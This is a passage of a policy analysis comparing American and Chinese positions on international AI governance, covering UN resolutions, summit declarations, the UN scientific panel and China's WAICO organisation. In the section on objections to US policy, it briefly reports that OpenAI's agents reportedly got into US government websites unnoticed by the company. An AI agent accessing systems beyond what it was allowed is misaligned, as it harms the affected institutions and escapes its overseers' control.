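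Just before the speeches, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed the call. Trump compared people who warn that AI could kill everyone to those who, he said, had predicted the same of global warming.

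Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on AI that same week. Kratsios then wrote on X that the United States was committed to diplomacy, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He did not explain what would count as drift. Exchanging test results presumably would not, and creating a standing secretariat with inspectors presumably would, but much of what two governments might want to agree on falls between these examples.

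Trump made his most sweeping statement on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. He described AI as "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, reports that he then opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI".

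Reports differ on whether Trump said "robust" or "globalist". Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on notes from the White House press pool, also has "robust". The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026), citing CBS News, has "globalist". "Robust" would mean he opposed strict rules of every kind, including American ones, while "globalist" would repeat his position from the UN. Two reports have "robust", but both may rely on the same notes.

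In either case, Trump was not opposing all government control of AI. Days earlier, his Commerce Department had tightened its rules on foreign data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips.

### The reasons, and the objections to them

Sovereignty is the reason American officials give most consistently. They told the UN disarmament committee that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty", and Digital Watch reported that they made the same argument in the Security Council debate. Voters have no way to remove a UN agency whose AI policy they dislike, as they can with an elected government.

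Guterres offered one answer at that debate when he pointed to nuclear arms control and aviation safety, where states agreed on rules and built institutions to handle dangerous technologies. Those states remained sovereign, and a government can even depart from an international aviation standard if it notifies the UN's aviation agency. International rules need not amount to "centralized control", but American officials seldom discuss the milder forms.

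A more serious objection is that a country that governs AI alone also makes decisions for everyone else. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, recounts that OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the American financial regulator in mid-2026, and that the company did not notice. Such agents can also get into the websites of a foreign government, which has no say in the rules under which OpenAI built them. After Kratsios's first UN speech, Axios (2025) raised the related problem that if an AI disaster happens, the United States may not be part of any global agreement on how to deal with it.

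A similar complaint applies to the offer of "sovereign AI ecosystems". A country that runs its public services on American chips and models depends on American permission to keep them running. Macron urged states not to become "vassals" of either superpower. Trump treated a supplier's power to switch off an AI system as an unacceptable risk for the American military in NSPM-11, and a foreign government has the same reason to worry about its American suppliers.

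The argument from innovation is that AI is developing quickly and approval systems are slow, so a rule that makes sense today may block something useful next year. Some poorer countries share this concern. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the UN in September 2026 that his country would not surrender its technological future "to paranoia", as Hendrix reported.

But the administration's argument works better against one country acting alone than against countries acting together. A government that slows only its own companies hands the lead to foreign ones. If a rule binds every frontier developer and governments can check compliance, no company falls behind for obeying it. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said at the 2025 debate that countries may not trust one another, so they need technology to verify agreements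 on AI, as they did for nuclear weapons. If that technology proves too weak, the administration's argument becomes much stronger, because a cheater could overtake everyone who complied.

The administration's alternative relies on the AI companies themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of large AI firms signed a "morally binding" commitment to internal controls. Görgen objects that the companies' own boards oversee the audits and that no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. Görgen's description suggests that Trump accepts that developers need some restraint but wants them to impose it themselves.

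The administration has repeatedly warned of censorship since Vance's speech. Many UN members censor their citizens, and a body with power over AI models could in principle press developers to suppress political speech. This is a fair objection to international rules on what models may say, but a weak one to limits on dangerous abilities, because a cap on computing power or a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon requires no view on politics. The objection is also harder for the administration to make since July 2025, when Trump barred the federal government from using models with ideological biases or social agendas, which requires American officials to judge the politics of AI models themselves.

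The fear of Chinese influence has a basis in fact, since Chinese companies do help write technical standards, and Beijing wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. But the less Washington contributes, the more room China has. When Kratsios spoke to the Security Council in September 2026 about American leadership in "superintelligence", China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke of solidarity and of investing in AI in other regions. The Action Plan seems to recognise this problem, because it calls for American diplomats to compete inside international bodies. A general rejection of global governance makes that harder, since other delegations can reasonably ask why they should accept American drafting suggestions for rules that Washington opposes.

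Skepticism about catastrophic risk and concern for AI companies' profits probably matter as much as the four considerations that officials cite. Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation" in 2025, according to CSIS, and a government that expects no catastrophe has little reason to support international safeguards. Altman, whose company benefits from the policy, told the Security Council in September 2026 that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Reuters, as relayed by TVBS, observed that Washington's aims at the G20 broadly matched those of the largest AI companies, nearly all of them American, and that safety requirements that delay new models could reduce their profits.

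### What remains open

The administration most firmly rejects giving an international body authority over AI. That rules out a world AI agency, binding UN rules and, judging by its requests to the G20, even new oversight bodies with weaker powers. It would also rule out MAGIC, the proposal for a single facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI.

The Trump administration still accepts talks between governments, as the dialogue with China shows, and security arrangements with close allies. In the week of Trump's 2026 UN speech, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced an AI defence partnership with the United States. The administration also accepts technical standards, and the Action Plan calls for Washington to fight for its preferences in standards bodies. American officials have stayed in the ten-member network of testing institutes that Biden's team founded, although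 NSPM-11 gives that work no support.

It is less clear whether the administration rejects limits agreed between two governments. Washington and Beijing could sign a treaty to cap their largest training runs and check each other's data centres directly, without an international body. Kratsios's rejection of global governance would not clearly cover such a treaty. Trump's words in Shenzhen would, if he meant them literally, because he opposed "anything to control and stifle" the technology. None of the administration's main texts proposes such a treaty or joint development of frontier AI with another state.

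### The biological weapons proposal

Trump has made one offer that would need international verification. On 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios's speech, he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by building an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2025), lists AI and efforts against biological weapons among the speech's subjects.

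The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Governments spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Verification is difficult because a laboratory that makes vaccines may use much the same equipment as one that makes weapons. AI could help by comparing governments' declarations with satellite images, trade records and scientific papers, and by picking out sites that deserve a closer look, but it could not replace access to the sites.

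Under this plan, AI would be used to check compliance with the treaty, and the treaty would place no limits on AI itself. Trump could therefore propose it without contradicting his position on global governance. A working system would still have required more cooperation than he described. China and Russia would not accept an accusation based on the output of an American model they could not examine, so the parties would have to agree on how to test the model, what data to give it and who may change it. Such an agreement would create a common testing standard, at least for one system.

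Little about the proposal has appeared in public since. The American statement to the disarmament committee five weeks after the speech predicts that AI will "increase confidence in arms control agreements" but does not mention the proposal. The omission is weak evidence, because the committee discusses biological weapons under a separate heading. In the same statement, the United States announced that it would not introduce its usual resolution on compliance with arms control treaties that year, but insisted that it still cared about the issue. NSPM-11, signed more than eight months after the speech, sets dozens of tasks for the agencies that would probably have to build such a system, but it does not mention biological weapons or assign anyone to work on verifying the convention.

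## What does China propose, and why through the United Nations?

China wants all states to write the rules for AI together, with the United Nations as the main forum. Xi Jinping set out this position in October 2023, and Chinese officials have repeated it with few changes since. The biggest addition is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials ask for far more international governance than American officials do, but their main proposals don't include building frontier models with other countries or letting foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

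### The 2023 Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. The forum opened on 17 October 2023, the same day the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on AI chips. China then sent the text to the UN Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). Such a letter puts a document on the UN's record without a vote and creates no obligations.

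The English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) lists what countries "should" do. The principle that has mattered most since then is that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. That would rule out a bargain like the one on nuclear weapons, in which a few states keep a technology and the rest promise not to acquire it. It is also hard to reconcile with MAGIC, the proposed single facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. A cap on training runs that applied to every country would be more compatible with it.

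China raises sovereignty almost as often. It says that companies supplying AI abroad should obey local law, and that no one should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". Many governments would welcome protection from foreign disinformation, but a government that censors its citizens can use the same words to demand that foreign models censor too. American officials say they fear this outcome.

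China also opposed forming "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI, and disrupting supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It named no country, but the description fits American chip controls. If other states accepted this principle in full, Washington would have to give up its main tool for slowing Chinese developers.

On safety, the Initiative calls for testing based on levels of risk and asks the organisations that develop AI to ensure it "always remains under human control". It does not define control, provide a test for it or set a penalty for losing it. Similarly, the clause on military AI asks major countries for a "prudent and responsible attitude" without ruling out any weapon.

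In the text's final sentence, China supported discussions at the UN on setting up "an international institution to govern AI". No American administration has gone that far. But China did not propose a design for the institution or describe what powers it should have. China also called for decisions by consensus, a gradual approach and full respect for differences between national policies. Under consensus, one government can block a rule, so such an institution could not have forced inspections on China.

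### What later texts added

The next major text was the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), issued in July 2024 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. It acknowledges "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics". It calls the UN the main channel for governing AI, encourages each country to write rules suited to its own conditions, and favours sharing experience of testing and certification. In *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (2024), Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, described the declaration as a way to extend and implement the Initiative. That is a fair description, because the declaration adds detail to the Initiative but no new duties.

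Premier Li Qiang was more concrete when he opened that conference. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2024), he wanted countries to promote joint technological research, cross-border data flows and free trade in equipment. Free trade in equipment would mean ending export controls on chips and the machines that make them.

Li spoke again in July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan. He called for the early formation of a global framework and rules with broad consensus, the state news agency Xinhua reported (Wang and Gong, 2025, *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework*). He also proposed WAICO, a global body for cooperation on AI. *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (Cao, 2025) presented the proposal as part of an effort to make AI development and governance more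 open and equitable.

The same day, the conference released *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), which calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". The plan covers computing infrastructure, open-source communities, data, energy use, technical standards and safety. Under the plan, governments would share information about threats and work on standards through existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union. It also supports the UN's scientific panel and annual dialogue on AI. Washington and Beijing had published rival plans within a week of each other, and each wanted more influence in some of the same standards bodies.

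On 1 September 2025, Xi launched a broader Global Governance Initiative at a summit in Tianjin. It is mostly about the UN system as a whole, and its principles include sovereign equality, international law and multilateralism. It includes AI, cyberspace and outer space among the new fields where China sees gaps in governance and wants the UN to take the central role. On 1 November, Xi promoted WAICO to Asia-Pacific leaders at the APEC meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea.

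Officials discussed WAICO again on 17 June 2026, when they presented a white paper on global governance. They said China was stepping up its preparations for the organization and welcomed all parties to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

Xi gave the fullest recent statement of China's position at the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026 (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). He asked countries to put in place laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. He wanted them to coordinate their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to form a consensus-based global framework "at an early date". He also asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is how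 Chinese officials usually describe the chip controls.

His call for speed is almost the same as Li's a year earlier, which suggests that little had happened in between. It also conflicts with his call for consensus, because nearly 200 governments rarely reach precise agreements quickly.

In the speech, Xi used milder language than usual about the UN, asking countries to "recognize the important role" it plays, whereas the Shanghai Declaration had called it the main channel. This is probably not a change of policy. Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said the same day that China had always advocated governing AI within the UN framework, according to a translated report on Webull, a stock-trading site. But Xi was announcing a new organisation outside the UN, which gave him some reason not to call the UN the main channel.

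| Text | What it asks states to do | Who would do it | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Respect equal rights and sovereignty, test AI by level of risk | Governments and developers, perhaps later a UN institution | No |
| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | Write national rules, share testing experience | Governments, with the UN as main channel | No |
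| Action Plan, July 2025 | Build infrastructure, agree on standards, share threat information | Governments, UN agencies, standards bodies | No |
| Global Governance Initiative, September 2025 | Close gaps in governing new fields, including AI | The UN | No |
| Xi at APEC, November 2025 | Support WAICO | WAICO | No |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Cooperate on training, access to AI and research | WAICO's Council and Secretariat | Yes, members that ratify it, once it is in force |
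| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Monitor AI, coordinate rules and standards | Governments, the UN and WAICO | No |

### WAICO

When Li proposed WAICO in 2025, its purpose was still vague. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Foreign Ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. No country formally announced its membership for almost a year, until the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which cited Reuters.

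Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". This wording could cover almost any activity, from training courses to safety rules.

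SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, gives a more detailed account. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can admit observers, including states that are not members, and set up working groups. WAICO has three priorities:

- Capacity building, through policy exchanges, training, technological cooperation and joint research.
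- Matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and helping members build open-source software together.
- Supporting the UN, in particular its development goals and the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

Most of the list concerns economic development. It doesn't include the guidelines that Ma expected to come first, though WAICO's working groups could still write them. Neither the Foreign Ministry's account nor SESEC's mentions any power to inspect developers, approve models or penalise a member.

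#### Membership

Most of the members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Ethiopia and Kenya, along with two European states, Belarus and Serbia. Qianlong (2026), a Beijing news site, reports that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November there were 38 founding members.

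SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's first 37 members cover nearly half of the world's land and people, though China alone accounts for 1.4 billion of the people. A better measure for frontier AI is how many members build it, and China is nearly the only one that does. SESEC's list does not include the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea or India.

Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the American-founded network of testing institutes. Three other WAICO countries, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, have joined the Global Partnership on AI, a group linked to the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich democracies), to which SESEC compares WAICO. These governments evidently see no need to choose a side, so WAICO is not simply an anti-American club. They may get training or cheap technology from both sides.

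#### Relation to the UN

WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter but does not belong to the UN. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, describes it as operating outside the UN system. The International Telecommunication Union, by contrast, has a formal agreement with the UN that defines their relationship.

Chinese officials deny that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) would conflict with the UN. In 2025 they called the planned organisation a "useful supplement" to the UN, which would remain the main channel, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. When a reporter asked Lin Jian in July 2026 how WAICO would relate to the UN's work on AI, he listed China's past support for the UN, including its sponsorship of the 2024 resolution on capacity building, but did not describe any division of labour.

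UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. He added that "every nation needs a seat at the table". His support makes it harder to accuse Beijing of undermining the UN, although he cannot speak for its members.

#### Progress by December 2026

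China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, less than four months after Wang signed it. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) listed the vote among the day's business. The one-sentence decision, which Beijing Daily (2026) published, contains no reservation or condition. Three days later another Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was the first member to ratify. He said it would now push to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries (Yicai, 2026).

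WAICO has a headquarters, a founding agreement and 38 founding members, but it was not yet operating in mid-November. According to SESEC's account, written after the July signings, WAICO's leadership and governance were still to be settled. A commentary in the Party newspaper Guangming Daily, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), described the organisation as still in preparation on 15 November and added that the state planning commission was working to make it operational. Giving this job to an economic ministry fits WAICO's main purpose, which is to spread the use of AI.

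Ratification is the most binding step China has taken on the international governance of AI. According to published accounts, however, it commits China to hosting and taking part in a forum for cooperation, so China gives up little control over its own developers.

### Joint development and inspection

If China were ready to pool frontier AI, it might offer in its texts to build the most advanced models with other states or to let outsiders see what Chinese laboratories are doing.

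The texts do mention joint work. In 2024, Li called for joint technological research. The 2025 Action Plan lists joint AI laboratories as one way to help countries build capacity, and WAICO's first priority includes joint research. These passages go further than NSPM-11, in which Trump assigned no agency to develop AI with allies. A generous reader could see them as an opening for joint work on frontier models, since they don't exclude such models.

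The joint research China proposes seems more modest than joint development of frontier models. The Action Plan and WAICO treat it as a form of capacity building, alongside training and infrastructure, and the intended partners are mostly developing countries. A joint laboratory with Laos or Zambia could adapt an existing model to local languages or crops without access to the methods a leading Chinese company uses to train its next model. It could hardly supply the chips to train one. None of the texts proposes a shared training run, a common pool of computing power for frontier models or joint decisions about when to release them.

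In the 2023 Initiative, China similarly called for global collaboration and the sharing of AI knowledge and open-source technology. Open-source release gives other countries a finished product but no part in building the next one.

At the 2025 Shanghai conference, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, supported an international consortium to address emerging risks, according to Outlook Business. This went further than his hosts' position. Chinese officials gave him a prominent platform, which indicates some interest in the idea, but his proposal is not evidence of government policy.

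China came closest to proposing inspection in the Initiative, where it asked for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, but it didn't specify who would do the reviewing. The sentence is addressed to the organisations that develop AI, and a nearby one calls for national laws, so it probably means that developers would answer to their own governments. Xi's 2026 call for monitoring and early warning also leaves open who would do it. A country could meet it with a domestic agency and never share the results.

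The Action Plan comes closest to an international check by suggesting platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. This would help move countries towards common testing standards, but it would not require China to allow any inspection visits. Mutual recognition also depends on each side trusting the other's testers, and there is little such trust between Beijing and Washington.

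China's stress on sovereignty makes the missing parts, such as inspection, harder to add later. Inspectors from an international body would examine Chinese companies under rules that China could not change alone. But respect for sovereignty need not exclude inspection if a state consents to it in a treaty. China is a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit chemical plants on its territory. Chinese officials have not used that precedent to propose inspections for AI.

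China sounds most like a supporter of strict limits when it says that AI must always remain under human control, but this principle has the same gap. A state could accept it and still train any model it liked, as long as it was confident in its own safeguards. To turn the principle into a limit, governments would need a threshold they could check, and the Chinese texts contain none.

### Why the United Nations?

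Chinese officials say their main reason is representation. A few rich countries wrote most of the early international texts on AI, and most developing countries had no part in this. CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, described WAICO as a response to the "Global South" (developing countries) and a way to narrow the digital divide. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from the Tsinghua University centre that takes part in the dialogue with Brookings, also credits WAICO with giving these countries more of a voice.

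This argument is strong because frontier AI can harm people in countries that have no say over it, and the UN is the only political forum to which nearly every state belongs. Guterres made much the same argument in Shanghai, saying that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI.

Critics think Beijing prefers the UN because it has more influence there. Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, and more than 130 of them belong to the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that often works with China. China does not belong to the G7, the OECD or the network of testing institutes. A government in that position would prefer the UN even if it did not care about fairness.

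Caixin Global saw in WAICO an ambition to lead global standards and infrastructure amid growing technological rivalry. Outlook Business put the aim of countering Western dominance in its headline. SESEC more cautiously compares WAICO to the Belt and Road and notes that most members have limited technological abilities, so it is an open question whether they will shape common standards or end up adopting Chinese ones. Adoption is a risk because a country that gets its models, training and technical advice from Chinese suppliers will find Chinese standards the easiest to follow, whatever the agreement provides about equality.

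China replies that other countries are the ones forming blocs. Guangming Daily's commentary accused "certain countries" of building digital walls and exclusive technological circles, and said China was building a stage for everyone. It also answered the suspicion that WAICO is for show by pointing to China's quick ratification. Xi made a similar argument in July when he said AI should be a "symphony" of international cooperation and never one country's solo (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*).

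The reply has some merit against the charge of exclusiveness, because any state can apply to join WAICO, whereas the members of the testing network chose one another. It is weaker on the question of China's influence. Open membership does not change the fact that China proposed the organisation, hosts it, ratified first and is by far its strongest member in AI.

The official reasons and the critics' explanation can both be true, because a forum with a large majority of developing countries is more representative and also suits Beijing. China's response to a UN decision against its interests, such as a demand that every frontier developer admit inspectors, would help distinguish between them, but China has not yet had to respond to one. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are not binding, consensus rules would let China block what it disliked, and China has a veto in the Security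 Council, the only UN body that can impose obligations on all members. China can therefore support a central role for the UN at little risk to its own laboratories.

The UN route is also slow for frontier AI, where models change within months. A limit would achieve little unless Washington and Beijing both accepted it, and their agreement alone would cover most frontier developers. Bringing in more than 190 other governments makes an agreement more legitimate but slower to reach. Chinese officials have partly allowed for this by talking to the United States directly.

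## How have the two governments voted and signed?

In 2024 the United States and China each brought an AI resolution to the UN General Assembly, and each co-sponsored the other's. They have usually taken different sides since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. China still supports UN work on civilian AI, while the United States has opposed a scientific panel it had earlier agreed to create. The two governments are closer on military AI, because neither has supported the texts that deal most directly with its own weapons.

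The table lists the main texts and votes. Vote counts run in the order for, against, abstaining. None of the texts is legally binding.

| Date | Text or event | What it asked for | United States | China | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Cooperation on the risks of frontier AI | Endorsed | Endorsed | 28 countries and the EU |
| Mar 2024 | General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe AI for development, narrower digital divides | Led | Co-sponsored | No vote |
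| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and ministers' statement | Cooperation among testing institutes, shared risk thresholds | Endorsed both | Endorsed neither | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU |
| July 2024 | General Assembly resolution on capacity building | Help for developing countries | Co-sponsored | Led | No vote |
| Sept 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action | Responsible military use of AI | Endorsed | Did not endorse | About 60 countries |
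| Sept 2024 | Global Digital Compact | A UN scientific panel and dialogue on AI, among much else | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | No vote |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Declined | Signed | About 60 signatories |
| Aug 2025 | Resolution setting up the panel and the Dialogue | Rules for both bodies | Let it pass | Let it pass | No vote |
| Dec 2025 | Resolution on AI in nuclear command | Human control of nuclear command systems | Against | Abstained | 118–9–44 |
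| Dec 2025 | Resolution on military AI | Informal talks in Geneva | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | 167–5–5 |
| Dec 2025 | Resolution on autonomous weapons | Progress towards negotiations | Against | Abstained | 164–6–7 |
| Feb 2026 | REAIM declaration, A Coruña | Responsible military use of AI | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | 35 of 85 countries present |
| Feb 2026 | Vote on the panel's members | Appointment of 40 experts | Against | For | 117–2–2 |
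| Feb 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Voluntary cooperation on access to AI | Endorsed | Endorsed | More than 80 countries |
| July 2026 | First Global Dialogue, Geneva | Discussion only | Sent a White House adviser | Sent its Geneva ambassador | Co-chairs' summary |
| Nov 2026 | Russian draft on AI governance | A UN role in civilian AI | Against | Did not co-sponsor | 79–57–47 in committee |

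### The summits

The Bletchley declaration is the only summit declaration on the dangers of frontier AI that both governments have endorsed. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out shared risk thresholds, the points at which a frontier model's abilities would pose a severe risk without safeguards. Shared thresholds would have moved governments towards common testing standards, the second step on the ladder of commitment. The United States endorsed the ministers' statement, but China did not, although it sent a delegation to the meeting.

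The two governments reversed positions in Paris in February 2025, when China signed the closing statement and the United States and Britain declined. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. Vice President Vance wanted his speech in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", according to *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

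The Paris statement, which China signed and the United States did not, is poor evidence of either government's position on frontier AI. It dealt mostly with access, jobs, energy use and the public interest, and set no limits on developers.

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 shows that the Trump administration will sign a declaration whose projects are voluntary and mostly about spreading the use of AI, a goal it shares with China. Kratsios rejected global governance at the summit, and the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented this as part of a pursuit of "real AI sovereignty". The United States then endorsed the declaration, as did China.

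The United States has also written its own joint statement, which favours a pro-growth approach to AI. It and 34 other countries signed the statement in June 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The administration evidently does not object to joint statements on AI policy as such.

### The resolutions of 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI on 21 March 2024. UN News' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reported that the United States led the resolution with the backing of more than 120 other countries. China was one of them. The resolution called for safe, secure and trustworthy AI that would help poorer countries develop, and it did not cover military uses. That September, the U.S. Department of State under Biden pointed out that every UN member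 had adopted the US-developed text by consensus.

China's resolution on AI capacity building followed on 1 July, with more than 140 co-sponsors. In it, the Assembly also called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which is close to the language Chinese officials use against American chip controls. The United States, under the Biden administration, co-sponsored the resolution but kept those controls.

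Sponsoring each other's resolutions was real cooperation, since either government could have declined or tried to weaken the text. But neither resolution required a government to change a law, reveal anything about a model or pay for anything. The resolutions overlapped on help for developing countries, where Washington and Beijing compete for support and neither wants to be seen opposing it.

The Global Digital Compact had more practical consequences. World leaders adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. In it they decided to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The Biden administration joined the consensus, so the United States had agreed to both before the Trump administration opposed them.

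### How the scientific panel works

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their governments.

The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep doing so. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the first 40 were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Two are American, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, so the United States has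 the maximum number of seats.

The panel's main task is to write an annual summary report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Assembly required the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts may describe dangers but may not tell governments how to respond. The panel can also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects, and its co-chairs can answer questions in the Assembly up to twice a year.

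The panel's experts have no right to see unpublished models, question a company or enter a data centre. Their job is to synthesize existing research, so they depend on what developers and outside scientists choose to publish. This seriously limits their work on frontier AI, because the leading companies keep their strongest models and much of their research private. The panel also has no budget of its own. The Secretariat supports it from existing resources, and governments, companies and foundations may contribute voluntarily.

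The first report came out in July 2026. Its co-chairs were Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to Tanner and colleagues, the report estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had about 15%. It also found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lagged behind. The experts warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicize the panel's work.

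Some governments doubt that the panel is politically neutral. Ukraine objected to an expert nominated by Russia who, according to the Ukrainian delegate, helps manage a leading state-owned bank. Britain urged the members to publish rules on how they use evidence and settle disagreements.

### How the Global Dialogue works

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is held for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners compare their approaches and hear the panel's report. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, then write a summary, which governments do not have to accept.

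The second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, could go slightly further. Its co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. This is the closest either the panel or the Dialogue comes to negotiation, and any result would still be advice to other diplomats. The Assembly may use the same review to decide whether to continue the two bodies. Neither is allowed to deal with military AI.

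More than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries attended the first session, on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States took part at working level, and Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, defended the UN as the main channel and said that countries should be free to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026).

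The written submissions sent in before the forum help explain why it suits Beijing. Organisers received more than 1,500, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A forum in which governments set the agenda will therefore tend to spend more time on capacity building, which China favours, and less on whether anyone should limit frontier models.

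The panel and the Dialogue both involve only the lowest level of commitment, exchanging information, most of which is already public.

### How the United States turned against the panel

The Trump administration did not oppose the panel at first. The Assembly adopted the August 2025 AI resolution without a vote, although any member could have demanded one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the United States did call a vote the same day on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

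A month later, the United States stayed away from the Dialogue's launch in New York, although Microsoft and Meta took part, according to CSIS. China's delegate there warned against letting AI governance become "a game of the club of wealthy nations".

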